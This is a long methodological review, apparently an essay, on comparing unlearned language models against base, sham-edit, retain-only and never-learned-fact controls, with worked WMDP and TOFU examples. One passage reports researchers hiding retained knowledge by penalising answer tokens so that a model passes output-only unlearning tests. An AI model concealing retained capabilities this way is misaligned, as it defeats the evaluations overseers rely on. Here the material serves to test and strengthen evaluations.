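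H is accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where random guessing would give 0.25. U is general usefulness, a weighted average of three tests. MMLU and AGIEval, which are mostly multiple-choice, each have a weight of 1/4. MT-Bench has a weight of 1/2 because it uses long answers and so also measures fluency.

One of the eight methods, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), lowered H from 0.70 to 0.24, a drop of 0.46. The usefulness scores were:

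U_base = 0.64/4 + 0.41/4 + 0.78/2 = 0.6525

U_edited = 0.59/4 + 0.37/4 + 0.76/2 = 0.62

Usefulness therefore fell by 0.0325, and the unlearning score is (0.46 − 0.0325)/0.45 = 0.95. The numerator is the BACI contrast with its sign reversed, where hazardous biology is the impact task and general usefulness is the control task. Dividing by 0.45 means that a model scores 1 if its hazardous knowledge falls to the level of guessing and its usefulness doesn't change.

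Gradient difference shows why the control matters. It lowered H to 0.25, almost as far as ELM did, so the two methods would have looked about equal if only the hazardous questions had been compared before and after. But the model's MT-Bench score also fell from 0.78 to 0.13, and the unlearning score was only 0.17.

The 0.95 could hide damage that ELM did to the model's knowledge of ordinary biology, because the control tasks are broad and such damage might not change their average much. The study has no sham edit to show what the training procedure does by itself. Che and colleagues saved eight versions per method and reported the one with the highest unlearning score, which somewhat inflates every method's result. All the versions came from one base model. The 0.95 also doesn't reflect how much of the ability returned when they attacked the edited models.

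The division can also make the score unstable when the denominator is small, so Wu and Lim, who use a similar ratio, report the absolute changes beside it. If a base model had scored only 0.30 on WMDP, the denominator would be 0.05, and a random change of one percentage point in the edited model's accuracy would move the unlearning score by 0.2. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same change moves it by about 0.02.

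The researcher should test the difference between the changes on the two tasks, rather than test each change separately. Suppose accuracy falls by 6 points on the hazardous task and 4 on the control task, each with a standard error of 2.5 points. Only the first drop is statistically significant, which may seem to show that the edit was selective. But the drops differ by only 2 points, and if their errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 3.5 points, so the difference isn't significant. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) makes the same argument about a study of language models.

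### Memorisation in the Pythia models

The closest explicit precedent, *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024), is about learning rather than forgetting. It uses difference-in-differences to estimate how much models memorise their training texts. It studies Pythia, a family of eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, whose developers published many checkpoints (versions saved during training).

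The treatment is training on a particular group of texts at step g. The outcome, Y, is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a text. The quantity they want to estimate is:

τ(g, c) = average of [Y_c(x; g) − Y_c(x; ∞)] over the texts x used at step g

Here c is the checkpoint at which the outcome is measured, and ∞ means that the model never trained on the text. The first term is observable, but the second is a counterfactual because the model did train on these texts.

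They replace it using held-out texts, which the model never trained on, and two assumptions. Parallel trends means that without training on them, the treated texts would have become easier to predict by the same average amount as the held-out texts. No anticipation means that training on a text has no effect before it happens. (Copies of a text elsewhere in the data could violate this, which is one reason to use a version of the data without duplicates, as they did.) The estimator is then:

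(T_c − T_(g−1)) − (V_c − V_(g−1))

T and V are the average outcomes for the treated and held-out texts, and g−1 is the last step before treatment.

In an invented example, the treated texts average −5,000 just before the model trains on them and −4,900 afterwards, while the held-out texts go from −5,100 to −5,060. Comparing the two groups only afterwards gives a difference of 160. But the treated texts were already 100 easier to predict before training, so the difference-in-differences is 160 − 100 = 60.

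The plain comparison is valid only if both groups are random samples of the same kind of text. They aren't if, for example, someone removed duplicates from the training texts but not from the held-out ones. Difference-in-differences can still work then, because it requires only parallel trends. Under mild conditions, its estimates also vary less, because subtracting each group's earlier average removes much of the variation in how hard the texts are.

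Lesci and colleagues followed 14,300 training texts and 2,000 held-out texts across 96 checkpoints. Larger models memorised more and for longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. Memorisation just after training on a text was stronger when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) was high. By the end of the first pass through the data, many of the memorisation effects were no longer detectable, and the texts seen last showed the strongest ones. The pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model could be predicted from the pattern in a 410-million-parameter model. These results come from one family of models trained mainly on English.

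The same estimator could measure forgetting, with the forget set as the treated texts and similar texts that the edit didn't use as controls. The parallel trends assumption would be harder to defend, though. The Pythia texts arrived in random order, so the held-out texts should resemble any group of them, but developers choose a forget set because it differs from other texts.

Other researchers have compared models instead of texts. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) runs each sentence through a Pythia model and a similarly sized model from another family, OLMo-2, and tests whether the model whose training data contained more copies of the sentence predicts it better. Comparing the two models on the same sentence controls for how hard that sentence is to predict. One family may still predict a particular author's writing better for unrelated reasons, so the analysis compares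 only sentences from the same book.

### Scores near the floor or the ceiling

Subtraction assumes that a disturbance would lower every task's score by the same number of points. This often fails for test scores, because they can't exceed 100% and rarely fall much below chance. Suppose a control task falls by 20 points and the hazardous task started at 35%. Subtraction then implies that without the edit the hazardous score would have been 15%, well below chance. *Causal Duration Analysis with Diff-in-Diff* (2024) describes the same problem at the upper limit. If the share of people who have found work must stay 20 points lower in one group of unemployed people than in another, no more than 80% of the first group can ever find work.

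Log-odds may help. For four-option questions, the tester first corrects for guessing:

k = (score − 0.25)/0.75

Here k is the share of questions the model knows, assuming it guesses the rest. The log-odds, or logit, is ln(k/(1 − k)). In the invented example below, a disturbance unrelated to hazardous knowledge halves the odds k/(1 − k) on every task.

| Task | Before | After | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
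|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 70.0% | 57.1% | −12.9 | −0.69 |
| Easy control | 95.0% | 90.6% | −4.4 | −0.69 |
| Hard control | 30.0% | 27.6% | −2.4 | −0.69 |

The edit seems to have removed 8.5 points of hazardous knowledge compared with the easy control, or 10.5 compared with the hard one. The contrast is zero in log-odds, which is the correct result in this case.

But log-odds aren't always the right scale. If the disturbance lowered every task's score by the same number of points, switching to log-odds would introduce an error, as *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) shows for yes-or-no outcomes in general. Roth and Sant'Anna prove that parallel trends holds on every scale essentially only when treatment is as good as random, when untreated outcomes don't change, or when some units meet the first condition and the rest meet the second.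 An untouched copy tested under fixed conditions has the further advantage of meeting the second condition, since its score doesn't change on any scale. This doesn't help with control tasks, because the edit itself may lower their scores. It is sensible to choose control tasks on which the base model scores about as well as it does on the hazardous task.

Log-odds also become unstable close to chance, where successful unlearning leaves a model. In the tests by Che and colleagues, RMU lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions from 0.70 to 0.26, a change of −4.7 in log-odds. If the edited model had scored 0.27, the change would have been −4.0. ELM lowered accuracy to 0.24, which makes k negative and the log-odds undefined.

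## What should an edited model be compared with?

So far, the edited model's scores have mostly been compared with those of its base model. A developer could also compare it with a copy given a sham edit, a retain-only model, or an unrelated model of about the same strength. The developer could also look inside the edited model and compare the facts it should have forgotten with similar facts that no model ever learned. Each comparison tests something different, and the work required ranges from a few minutes of testing to a complete training run.

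### The base model

Comparing an edited model with its base model under identical conditions shows how much the edit changed the score, but not what score to aim for. Suppose accuracy on hazardous biology falls from 70% to 40%. Guessing would give 25%, but a model that had never read anything hazardous might still reach 40% by reasoning from ordinary biology. In that case, 40% is the score to aim for. If such a model would reach only 30%, the edited model probably retains some hazardous knowledge.

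A single base model is also weak evidence about an unlearning method in general. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained an image classifier 75 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. They then ran several unlearning methods ten times on each copy. One method, selective synaptic dampening, shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set. Their corrected version of it involves no chance, so it gives the same result every time it starts from the same classifier. Across the 75 classifiers, though, accuracy on the forgotten class had a standard deviation of roughly 21 percentage points. (They had not tuned this version, which may have made it less stable.)

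A researcher who ran the method ten times from one classifier would have seen perfect agreement between runs but learned little about how the method works on other classifiers. A developer who only wants to know what happened to the model about to be released needs to compare it only with its own base model.

### A sham edit

A 2025 study by Tutek and colleagues shows what can go wrong without a sham edit. Language models often write out reasoning steps before answering, and the study tested whether those steps reflect what a model relies on when it answers directly. Tutek and colleagues used NPO to make the model unlearn one written step, then asked the question again without letting it write any reasoning. If the answer changed, they concluded that the model had relied on the content of that step.

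The training itself might have changed the answer, regardless of what the model unlearned. In *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026) therefore added two sham edits. In one, the model unlearned an irrelevant sentence of similar length from the same set of questions and answers. In the other, it unlearned the original reasoning step with its words shuffled. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, averaged over four question sets, the answer changed in 36.3% of cases after the real edit, 22.1% after the irrelevant sentence and 24.7% after the shuffled words. In one case, the model stopped answering "eyeglasses" when asked which object refracts light, after unlearning a sentence about how long something takes to decompose.

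The counting rule explains part of this. A question counted as changed if any edited model gave a new answer. Each step had five edited models, so a question with six steps had thirty chances to change. The share of questions counted as changed rose with the number of steps for the sham edits as well as the real one. A sham edit's rate includes this kind of inflation even if nobody has noticed it.

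Mitsuhashi and colleagues subtract the sham rate from the real one and attribute the remaining 14.2 points to the content of the step. This assumes that the two effects add up. If the training instead changes 22.1% of answers at random, and losing the content changes some share of the other 77.9%, that share is 14.2/77.9, or about 18%. The choice of scale matters here too, though less than leaving out the sham edit. In the 70-billion-parameter model, real and sham edits differed much less. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that larger models have more alternative routes to an answer, but they haven't tested this.

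A sham edit should disturb the model about as much as the real one, which is hard to arrange. Some sentences may change the weights more than others of the same length, and a model may partly reconstruct a shuffled sentence. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (2026) recommends matching the number of training steps and gradient calculations, as well as the total running time.

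For RMU, a reasonable sham edit would push the activations in the same random direction on harmless text, such as text about medieval history, for the same number of steps and with the same retain term. If accuracy on hazardous biology fell as far as it did after the real edit, the drop would have little to do with the hazardous text. If only the real edit lowered accuracy, the drop would depend on what the edit targeted, but this comparison wouldn't show whether the edit had removed the knowledge or only scrambled the activations that give access to it.

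### A model that never saw the forget set

A retain-only model provides a target score for the edited model, which the base model does not. If the retain-only model scores 40% on hazardous biology, the edited model should also score about 40%. A much lower score suggests that the edit did something other than remove knowledge.

It is difficult to decide what to leave out of the comparison model's training. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two aims that researchers usually call by one name. Untraining reverses the effect of particular examples, so the edited model should match one trained on everything else. Unlearning, in the paper's narrower sense, removes the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent, so the edited model should match one trained without any instance of it. For example, suppose the forget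 set, the examples to be removed, contains two circles and a star, and the rest of the training data has many circles but few stars. A model trained without the forget set still recognises the circles but gets the star wrong. Unlearning would remove the concepts of both shapes.

The distinction depends on how much a model memorises. The memorisation score of a training example x is

mem(x) = P(correct on x, if trained on x) − P(correct on x, if not trained on x)

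where the probabilities cover the randomness of training. If every example in the forget set scores near zero, untraining requires no change to the model, because it would have got those examples right anyway. Unlearning may still require a large change.

Suppose a forget set holds 1,000 papers about a toxin, and another 5,000 documents in the training data contain the same information. A model trained without the 1,000 papers would still know how to make the toxin. An edited model could match it perfectly and remain just as dangerous. The right comparison is a model trained without all 6,000, which usually means finding documents that nobody has identified. Triantafillou and colleagues add that the forget sets used on large language models may not have been in the training data at all, and that some general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, come from no identifiable set of examples.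 A retain-only model is therefore a good control for a request to delete someone's records and a poor one for most dangerous capabilities. (Developers who filter hazardous text out before training come closest to building the right one.)

Using invented facts avoids the problem of unidentified documents. It also lets researchers control how much of the material a model has been exposed to, as *LACUNA* (2026) explains.

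The order of training also matters. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on the same four datasets (instructions, TOFU's invented authors, mathematics and refusals), placing the refusals first, second, third or last. They then made every model unlearn the refusals in the same way. In Llama-3.1-8B, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the log probability of the refusals about five times as much when the model had learned them first as when it had learned them last. In a smaller experiment, unlearning one wording of an unsafe reply also suppressed a second wording in only two of six training orders.

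Yu and colleagues conclude that matching a retrained model is an ill-posed goal for methods that use only the forget set, since models trained on the same data can end up different from each other. This objection applies when all the models are compared with a single retrained model, but a developer could give each model its own target by repeating its training stages in their original order without the forget set. Gradient ascent would still miss some of these targets if it ran for long. For a linear model, Yu and colleagues prove that the gap between two models trained on the same data grows exponentially with the number of gradient ascent steps, so at least one of them must end up far from its target.

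Even models retrained on identical data differ from one another. *SUPREME* (Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues, 2026) compared edited and retrained face classifiers over ten seeds. In the case that varied most between seeds, the edited model was on average 55 points less accurate than the retrained one on the forget set, with a standard deviation of 38 points. Much of that spread may come from the photographs rather than from retraining, because each seed drew a new forget set of at most 18 photographs, and a single photograph changes accuracy by more than five points.

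### Facts that no model ever learned

In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) built retain-only models and a substitute that takes less compute, then checked how well the substitute worked. They used nine open models from five families, none larger than 1.7 billion parameters, with five random seeds each, for a total of 45 combinations of model and seed, which they call cells.

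In each cell they trained the original model further on eight invented facts mixed with Wikipedia text. Four facts were the forget set, and the other four had to stay because otherwise a method could succeed just by restoring the original model. Unlearning starts from the resulting injected model. They also repeated the training without the four forget-set facts to get a closely matched retain-only model.

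They then produced 820 edited models with several methods and settings. Some methods used gradient ascent or NPO with a retain term. Others trained the injected model to imitate the original on the facts to be forgotten, subtracted the weight changes that come from learning those facts, or switched off selected weights.

The substitute for the retain-only model is a set of 16 more invented facts of the same kind, which no model ever saw. The comparison is

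contrast = [L_edited(F) − L_original(F)] − [L_edited(P) − L_original(P)]

F is the set of forgotten facts, and P is the set of facts the model never learned. L is the loss on the correct answers, phrased in ways not used in any training. Yang and Yeung measure it in nats (natural-log units). A loss one nat lower means a probability about 2.7 times as high.

This is the BACI contrast, with the forgotten facts as the impact site and the never-learned facts as the control site. "Before" is the original model, "after" is the edited one, and the intervention is both learning the facts and unlearning them. Complete unlearning should make the forgotten facts look like the never-learned ones, giving a contrast of about zero. A negative contrast means that some knowledge remains. The parallel-trends assumption is unusually easy to defend here, because the same procedure generated both sets of facts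 from different random seeds.

In an invented example, the original model has a loss of 9.0 nats on the forgotten facts and 9.4 on the never-learned ones. Learning the forgotten facts lowers the loss on them to 1.0. After unlearning, the losses are 7.0 and 10.4. The contrast is (7.0 − 9.0) − (10.4 − 9.4) = −3.0. The edit raised the loss on unfamiliar facts by 1 nat, and after allowing for that, the loss on the forgotten facts is still 3 nats lower than it would be if the model had never learned them. A comparison with the injected model alone would suggest thorough forgetting, because the loss on those facts rose by 6 nats.

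The "before" model has to be the original, not the injected one. The injected model has already learned F but not P, so subtracting its losses would hide the difference the test is meant to detect. In the example, if the injected model also had a loss of 9.4 on P, the contrast would be +5.0.

Yang and Yeung rank the four changes on forgotten facts among the 16 on never-learned facts, rather than testing the difference between averages, and reject an edited model if the four are significantly lower. On phrasings they had held back until then, this screen rejected the injected model in all 45 cells and accepted the retain-only model in 44. It also rejected 498 of the 820 edited models. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a test on four facts can easily miss a small remainder of the knowledge.

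Researchers often check whether an edited model's predictions match a retain-only model's on the phrasings that appeared in training. The screen shows that a method can do well on this check by suppressing those phrasings while leaving the fact in place. On new phrasings, edited models that did well on the check had losses averaging 2.82 nats below the never-learned level (confidence interval 2.48 to 3.16). They gave the correct answers a probability about 17 times as high as they would have given facts they had never met. The screen rejected 77% to 87% of the models edited by gradient ascent, NPO or imitation of the original. Methods that changed weights directly made models forget the facts across phrasings, but also damaged facts that should have stayed.

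Never-learned facts are a bad control when a model can infer the forgotten ones. On TOFU, the retain-only model's loss was only 0.5 to 2 nats on authors it had never seen, because the answers follow a predictable style, but about 8 on newly written questions. The screen rejected every edited model, although no method could reasonably have reached 8. To check for this problem, Yang and Yeung propose giving the original model the evidence for a fact and measuring how much worse it still predicts the fact than the injected model does. In a controlled experiment, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true gap between the retain-only and injected models.

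### Checking the standard against the retain-only model

Yang and Yeung first set three fixed requirements for a successful edit. The edited model had to pass the screen and have a loss of at most 0.5 nats on the facts it was meant to keep. After further training on the forgotten facts, its predictions on other text also had to return to within 0.5 nats of the injected model's. Only 3 of the 820 edited models met all three requirements.

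The retain-only model met all three thresholds in just 1 of 45 cells, so failures to meet them don't show that unlearning almost never works. The injected model, which had learned the facts that should stay, met the 0.5-nat limit on those facts in only 4 cells. When Yang and Yeung gave it the same further training, it drifted more than 0.5 nats from its own earlier predictions in 31 cells. The thresholds were too strict for these models, and finding that out required testing the models that should have passed.

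A better tolerance is the amount by which retrained models differ from each other. Yang and Yeung repeated the retraining three times in one cell of each family and compared the changes in loss, fact by fact. The gap that 90% of the comparisons fell within ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats across the five families, with a median of 0.93. These figures are rough because there were only three retrainings per family.

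With these tolerances, 38 edited models passed, in 15 of the 45 cells. But 29 of them belonged to the Qwen family, where retraining was noisiest. Only 4 passed when the strictest family's tolerance was applied to every family. Noisy retraining makes the standard easier to meet, so "no different from retraining" is a weaker result for Qwen than for the other families.

The tests also failed to catch deliberate concealment. Yang and Yeung took the injected model, which still had all its knowledge, and subtracted 10 from the raw scores of the tokens in the forgotten answers. In 12 of 45 cells, this model passed every test that involved only running it, because the penalty happened to put its loss close to the retain-only model's. They had not tuned the penalty to the tests, and someone who did would presumably succeed more often. According to Yang and Yeung, detecting the concealment requires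 either further training, which brings the answers back at once, or access to the model's internals.

### Comparing activations

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) argue for examining the models' internals. They point out that comparing an edited model with its base shows how much it has changed, while comparing it with retrained models shows whether it has changed in the way that forgetting would produce. Matching answers don't establish this, because two models can give identical outputs from different activations.

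In one study, researchers trained image classifiers to recognise ten kinds of object and tried to make them forget one. As a reference, they trained ten models without that class, each with a different seed. They used centred kernel alignment to measure how similar the models' activations were on images of the forgotten class. This measure compares how two models arrange the same inputs relative to each other, and equals 1 when the arrangements match. Pairs of retrained models mostly scored between 0.78 and 0.84. An eleventh retrained model, kept aside as a check, averaged 0.80, while the base model scored 0.58.

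Selective synaptic dampening reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0%, the same as retraining, and kept 97.4% on the others. Judged by its outputs, the method worked, but the edited models' similarity to the retrained models was only 0.60, barely higher than the base model's. This difference affected how quickly the models relearned the class. When Yong and colleagues trained them further on five images of it, the edited models regained 90% accuracy on the class after 25 to 35 passes. Seven of the ten retrained models needed 44 to 48 passes, and the other three never reached 90%.

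However, low similarity doesn't necessarily mean that knowledge remains. Another method, Amnesiac, had a similarity of just 0.09, yet none of its three runs recovered the class. The edit may have damaged the model's activations so badly that they were far from those of the retrained models. The comparison can show that an edit did not reproduce the effect of retraining, but distinguishing leftover knowledge from damage takes further tests. The comparison also required ten retrained models, which is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a large language model.

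### A different model of similar strength

Outsiders without access to the base model may have to compare the edited model with a different one, which can at least show whether the edited model's scores are unusual. In the tests described earlier, the unedited Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct both scored about 6 points higher on WMDP's biology questions than on MMLU. After RMU, Zephyr-7B scored 26 points lower on the biology questions than on MMLU. Someone without the base model could reasonably suspect an edit, although two models are far too few to establish what is normal.

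When an edit weakens some abilities more than others, it is unclear what a model of "similar strength" is. Ataee and Triantafillou tested a variant of RMU that left a model scoring 27% on hazardous biology, 71% on college biology and 31% on virology. Models edited with three other methods scored 70% on hazardous biology, 77% or 78% on college biology and 53% or 54% on virology. A tester would need a fairly strong comparison model to match the first model's college biology score, but a very weak one to match its virology score.

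Models that match on every available test may still respond differently to the same edit. Yu and colleagues found pairs of fine-tuned Llama models that had seen the same data and made nearly identical predictions before unlearning, yet their predictions diverged during it. Models from different companies have much less in common. If a company has a version of its model without refusal training, that version is a much closer match for the refusal-trained model than any competitor's model.

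### What each comparison is worth

The table ranks the comparisons from strongest to weakest by what they can establish about forgetting.

| Comparison | What it can establish | Where it fails | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several retain-only models | Whether the edited model behaves as if it had never seen the forget set | The forget set misses some hazardous text | A training run for each |
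| Never-learned facts | Whether answers still reveal knowledge of the forgotten facts | The model can infer the facts, or no earlier model exists | More test questions |
| Sham edit | Whether the drop depends on what the edit targeted | The sham disturbs the model less than the real edit | Another edit for each |
| Base model | How much the edit changed the score | It gives no target | Another test |
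| Different model | Whether the scores look unusual | The models differ in many other ways | Another test |

Using never-learned facts as the comparison takes no extra training, but Yang and Yeung could do this because they had taught the models the facts themselves and still had the original model. A company that wants to remove virology from a finished model has no copy that learned everything except virology. It could write questions about invented viruses, but it would have no earlier scores to correct for any difference in difficulty between the invented and real questions.

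For hazardous knowledge in a large model, the practical minimum is to compare the edited model with the base model and several sham edits, including on control tasks close to the target. This takes a few times as much compute as the edit itself, which is usually far less than training the model takes. These comparisons can show that an edit specifically lowered performance on hazardous questions, but not how a model without the knowledge would have performed.

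Retain-only models are more useful for choosing a method beforehand, in tests on small models and invented facts. Lanyon and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU in about ten minutes, so a researcher could make twenty retain-only versions in an afternoon. A method that fails these tests is hardly worth trying on a larger model, but passing them is easier than succeeding on the larger model, because the method only has to remove a few facts that the small model has just learned.

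## What besides lost ability can lower a test score?

An edited model can score lower than its base model without having lost any ability. The most familiar cause is a tester counting refusals as wrong answers, but the answer key, the marking rule and the choice of which version to report can also lower the score. A 2023 dispute about GPT-4 began with a before-and-after test that had several of these problems.

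### The GPT-4 primes dispute

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared OpenAI's March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In one test, GPT-4 had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The first version of the paper reported an accuracy of 97.6% in March and 2.4% in June. Journalists reported this as a decline, for instance in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

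But all 500 numbers in that test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested the same models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. Both versions typically listed the factors to check, then gave an answer without doing the divisions. On a list of primes, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%, but both score 50% on an even mix of primes and composites. On this account, GPT-4 was equally bad at the task in both months and only its guess had changed.

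The revised paper gives different figures for telling primes from composites, 84% in March and 51% in June. If about half of the numbers were prime, giving the same answer every time would not score 84%, so the March version must have recognised many composites. These may have been numbers with small factors, which Narayanan and Kapoor had left out. Performance may therefore really have declined, though by much less than the first version reported. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the decline to the June version less often following instructions to reason step by step, a change in behaviour that another prompt might have reversed.

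Chen and colleagues also reported that GPT-4 had become worse at writing code. They counted a program as correct only if the whole reply ran unedited, and the June version had begun to add other text around its code. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that Chen and colleagues had not checked whether the programs themselves worked. A tester who keeps the raw replies can strip the extra text and score both versions again.

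A lopsided answer key can distort unlearning tests too. For *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) wrote multiple-choice questions on subjects both close to hazardous biology and far from it. The correct answer is C for 44.1% of them and A for only 10.2%, so a model that knew nothing would score much higher by always choosing C than by always choosing A. If an edit changes how a model guesses, the imbalance can therefore affect comparisons between the base model and the edited one, although Rinberg and colleagues argue that it doesn't because both get the same questions. Shuffling the options prevents this distortion.

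A score can also drop because the model lost access to a tool. A model that can run code can reliably check whether a number is prime, so if the tester switched off the code tool between the two test dates, the score would drop sharply even if the weights hadn't changed. An unedited model tested with the same settings as the edited one on each date would show a similar drop, which would suggest that the settings caused it.

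### Letters or text

A tester can mark a multiple-choice question in at least two ways, which Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, define as follows:

by letter: the letter ℓ with the highest P(ℓ | question and options)

by text: the answer a with the highest (1/|a|) · log P(a | question)

Here |a| is the number of tokens in the answer. Each extra token lowers an answer's total probability, so dividing by |a| keeps long answers from being penalized for their length. For example, if a one-token answer has a log probability of −2 and a four-token answer has −6, the averages are −2 and −1.5, and the longer answer is selected. Marking by letter gives the model all four options and requires only a choice, while marking by text gives it only the question.

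The two rules can lead to opposite verdicts. When Feng and colleagues trained unlearned models a little further, the models recovered roughly the base model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions if marked by letter. They did not if marked by text, and models unlearned with NPO fell especially far short. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues put an optimised string of characters before each question. Accuracy was 53.9% by letter but 26.3% when the model had to write out the answer. The first figure suggests that much of the knowledge was still there, and the second that most of it was out of reach. (The string may also have supplied some of the answers itself.)

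These percentages are not directly comparable, because guessing a letter is right about 25% of the time and guessing a written answer is usually right much less often. A base model may also get fewer questions right when it writes out answers than when it picks them from a list. Testers therefore need the base model's score in every format to compare the drops.

In a further experiment, Feng and colleagues applied three rules to the same two methods, RMU and NPO. For 100 questions in each of WMDP's three subjects, they looked for the shortest string that would make Zephyr-7B answer correctly, and counted a success if the string was shorter than a set limit.

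- When the correct letter had to beat only the other three letters, both methods lowered the success rate slightly.
- When it had to beat every token in the vocabulary, both lowered it a lot.
- When the model had to write out the answer, RMU lowered the success rate in biology and cybersecurity, but NPO tended to raise it above the base model's.

The difference between the first two results suggests that the edited models had partly stopped answering in letters, which can happen without any loss of knowledge. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results for every format side by side.

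### Damage to the model's writing

An edit can also make a model worse at everything. The methods Che and colleagues tested included Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), which is meant to make unlearning hard to undo, and representation rerouting, which redirects the model's activations on hazardous text. The table compares both with gradient difference.

| Model | Hazardous biology | MMLU | MT-Bench |
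|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

The models trained with gradient difference and TAR lost only a moderate amount on MMLU, but their long answers on MT-Bench showed that they could hardly write. Che and colleagues also read some of the output and found that both models often struggled with basic fluency. MMLU is a poor control for this kind of damage because its answers are single letters.

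*Learning What to Forget* (2026) adds two checks to MMLU that are easy to run. One is a repetitiveness score, which flags output that keeps repeating the same phrases. The other is a judge model that compares replies from the original and edited models. The replies are labelled only "Assistant 1" and "Assistant 2", and the judge's instructions don't mention unlearning, so the judge can't favour a reply because it came from the original model.

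### Answers that only look forgotten

Researchers often score written answers by comparing them with the original wording. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from TOFU in which this goes wrong. The paper uses three measures, and a lower value on each should mean that the model has forgotten more. They are the probability of the original answer, ROUGE-L (how much of the original wording reappears in the same order), and the truth ratio (which compares the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers).

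After gradient ascent, a small Llama model answered a question about the professions of an author's parents by repeating the word "always". Probability, ROUGE-L and truth ratio all fell to 0.00, which would normally count as perfect forgetting. After NPO, the model answered a question about another author's language with "She mainly writes in English." This was correct, but shorter than the original answer and worded differently. The probability of the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, ROUGE-L from 1.00 to 0.20 and the truth ratio from 0.63 to 0.34.

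The second example is weaker evidence than it seems, because English is an obvious guess and a retain-only model might well give the same reply. A question that a model without the fact usually gets wrong would be better. To catch both kinds of failure, Li, Wang and colleagues had a language model rate replies from 0 to 5 on how natural they were and how much they differed from the original answer.

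In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested such measures on models already known to have or lack the relevant facts. They trained 30 models on the TOFU facts to be forgotten, presented in various forms, and 30 on similar text without those facts. For each measure they calculated the AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen model with the facts above a randomly chosen model without them, so random guessing would score 0.5.

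ROUGE scored 0.79, so it got about one pair in five wrong. The truth ratio scored 0.95. Extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer a model must be given to complete the rest, scored 0.92 and was the most reliable measure overall. The plain probability of the answer scored 0.82, and it often shifted when Dorna and colleagues stored the weights less precisely, as a company might to serve a model more cheaply. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) reports similar differences among 13 measures for models that also process images.

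Even a good measure misleads researchers if they assume that more forgetting is always better. On a combined scale where higher scores mean less remaining knowledge, the retain-only model scored 0.31 and the model edited with gradient difference scored 0.97. The edited model seemed to know much less about the authors than the retain-only model, which had never read about them.

### Spillover

General benchmarks can miss damage to subjects close to the target, as the earlier tests of RMU on neighbouring text showed. Rinberg and colleagues therefore measure the loss at every distance from the target:

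R(x) = average of [base accuracy on c − edited accuracy on c] over topics c at distance x

They took 584 topics from WMDP's biology questions and found the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest in meaning to each. A language model then wrote five questions about each article, which gave 352,961 different questions. For influenza B, the nearest articles cover other flu viruses, those ranked around 200th cover broader groups of viruses, and those beyond 500th are mostly unrelated, such as lists of films. Some matches are odd, such as blood oranges and an album called Agent Orange among the neighbours of the herbicide Agent Orange.

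An accuracy loss that fades with distance from the unlearned topic suggests spillover, while one that persists at every distance suggests general damage to the model. On the models that Che and colleagues released, ELM's loss faded smoothly. The models trained with gradient difference or TAR lost accuracy at all distances, which fits their poor writing. Representation rerouting barely reduced accuracy on distant topics. The pattern of loss for ELM was nearly the same on four base models.

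The edited models generally did much better on the new questions than on WMDP's, even when the topic was the same. This may be because WMDP tests specialist knowledge, while the new questions test facts from an encyclopaedia. Rinberg and colleagues suggest instead that the methods suppressed only the exact items used in training, but this seems less likely because Che and colleagues trained these models on biology papers, not on WMDP's questions.

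Training on retain material can also affect scores on forget material. Feng and colleagues turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten per author, and trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, on up to 500 of them. Its accuracy rose on questions about authors it had never read about. Facts about one invented author shouldn't reveal facts about another, so the model had probably learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written.

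An edit that disturbed such regularities could lower a score without removing any facts. A tester can find out how much these regularities contribute by giving the same further training to a model that never saw the forget set.

### Side effects nobody tested for

Benchmarks can reveal damage only in the areas they cover. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, describe a way to search more widely:

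1. They group similar prompts and have the base and edited models answer all of them in free text.
2. A language model reads about 20 pairs of replies from one group and describes how the two models differ.
3. A second language model gets this description and replies to other prompts from the group, without knowing which model wrote them. It rates how well each reply fits the description of one model or the other.
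4. A Mann-Whitney test checks whether the ratings separate the two models. A correction for multiple tests keeps the expected share of false findings at or below 5%.

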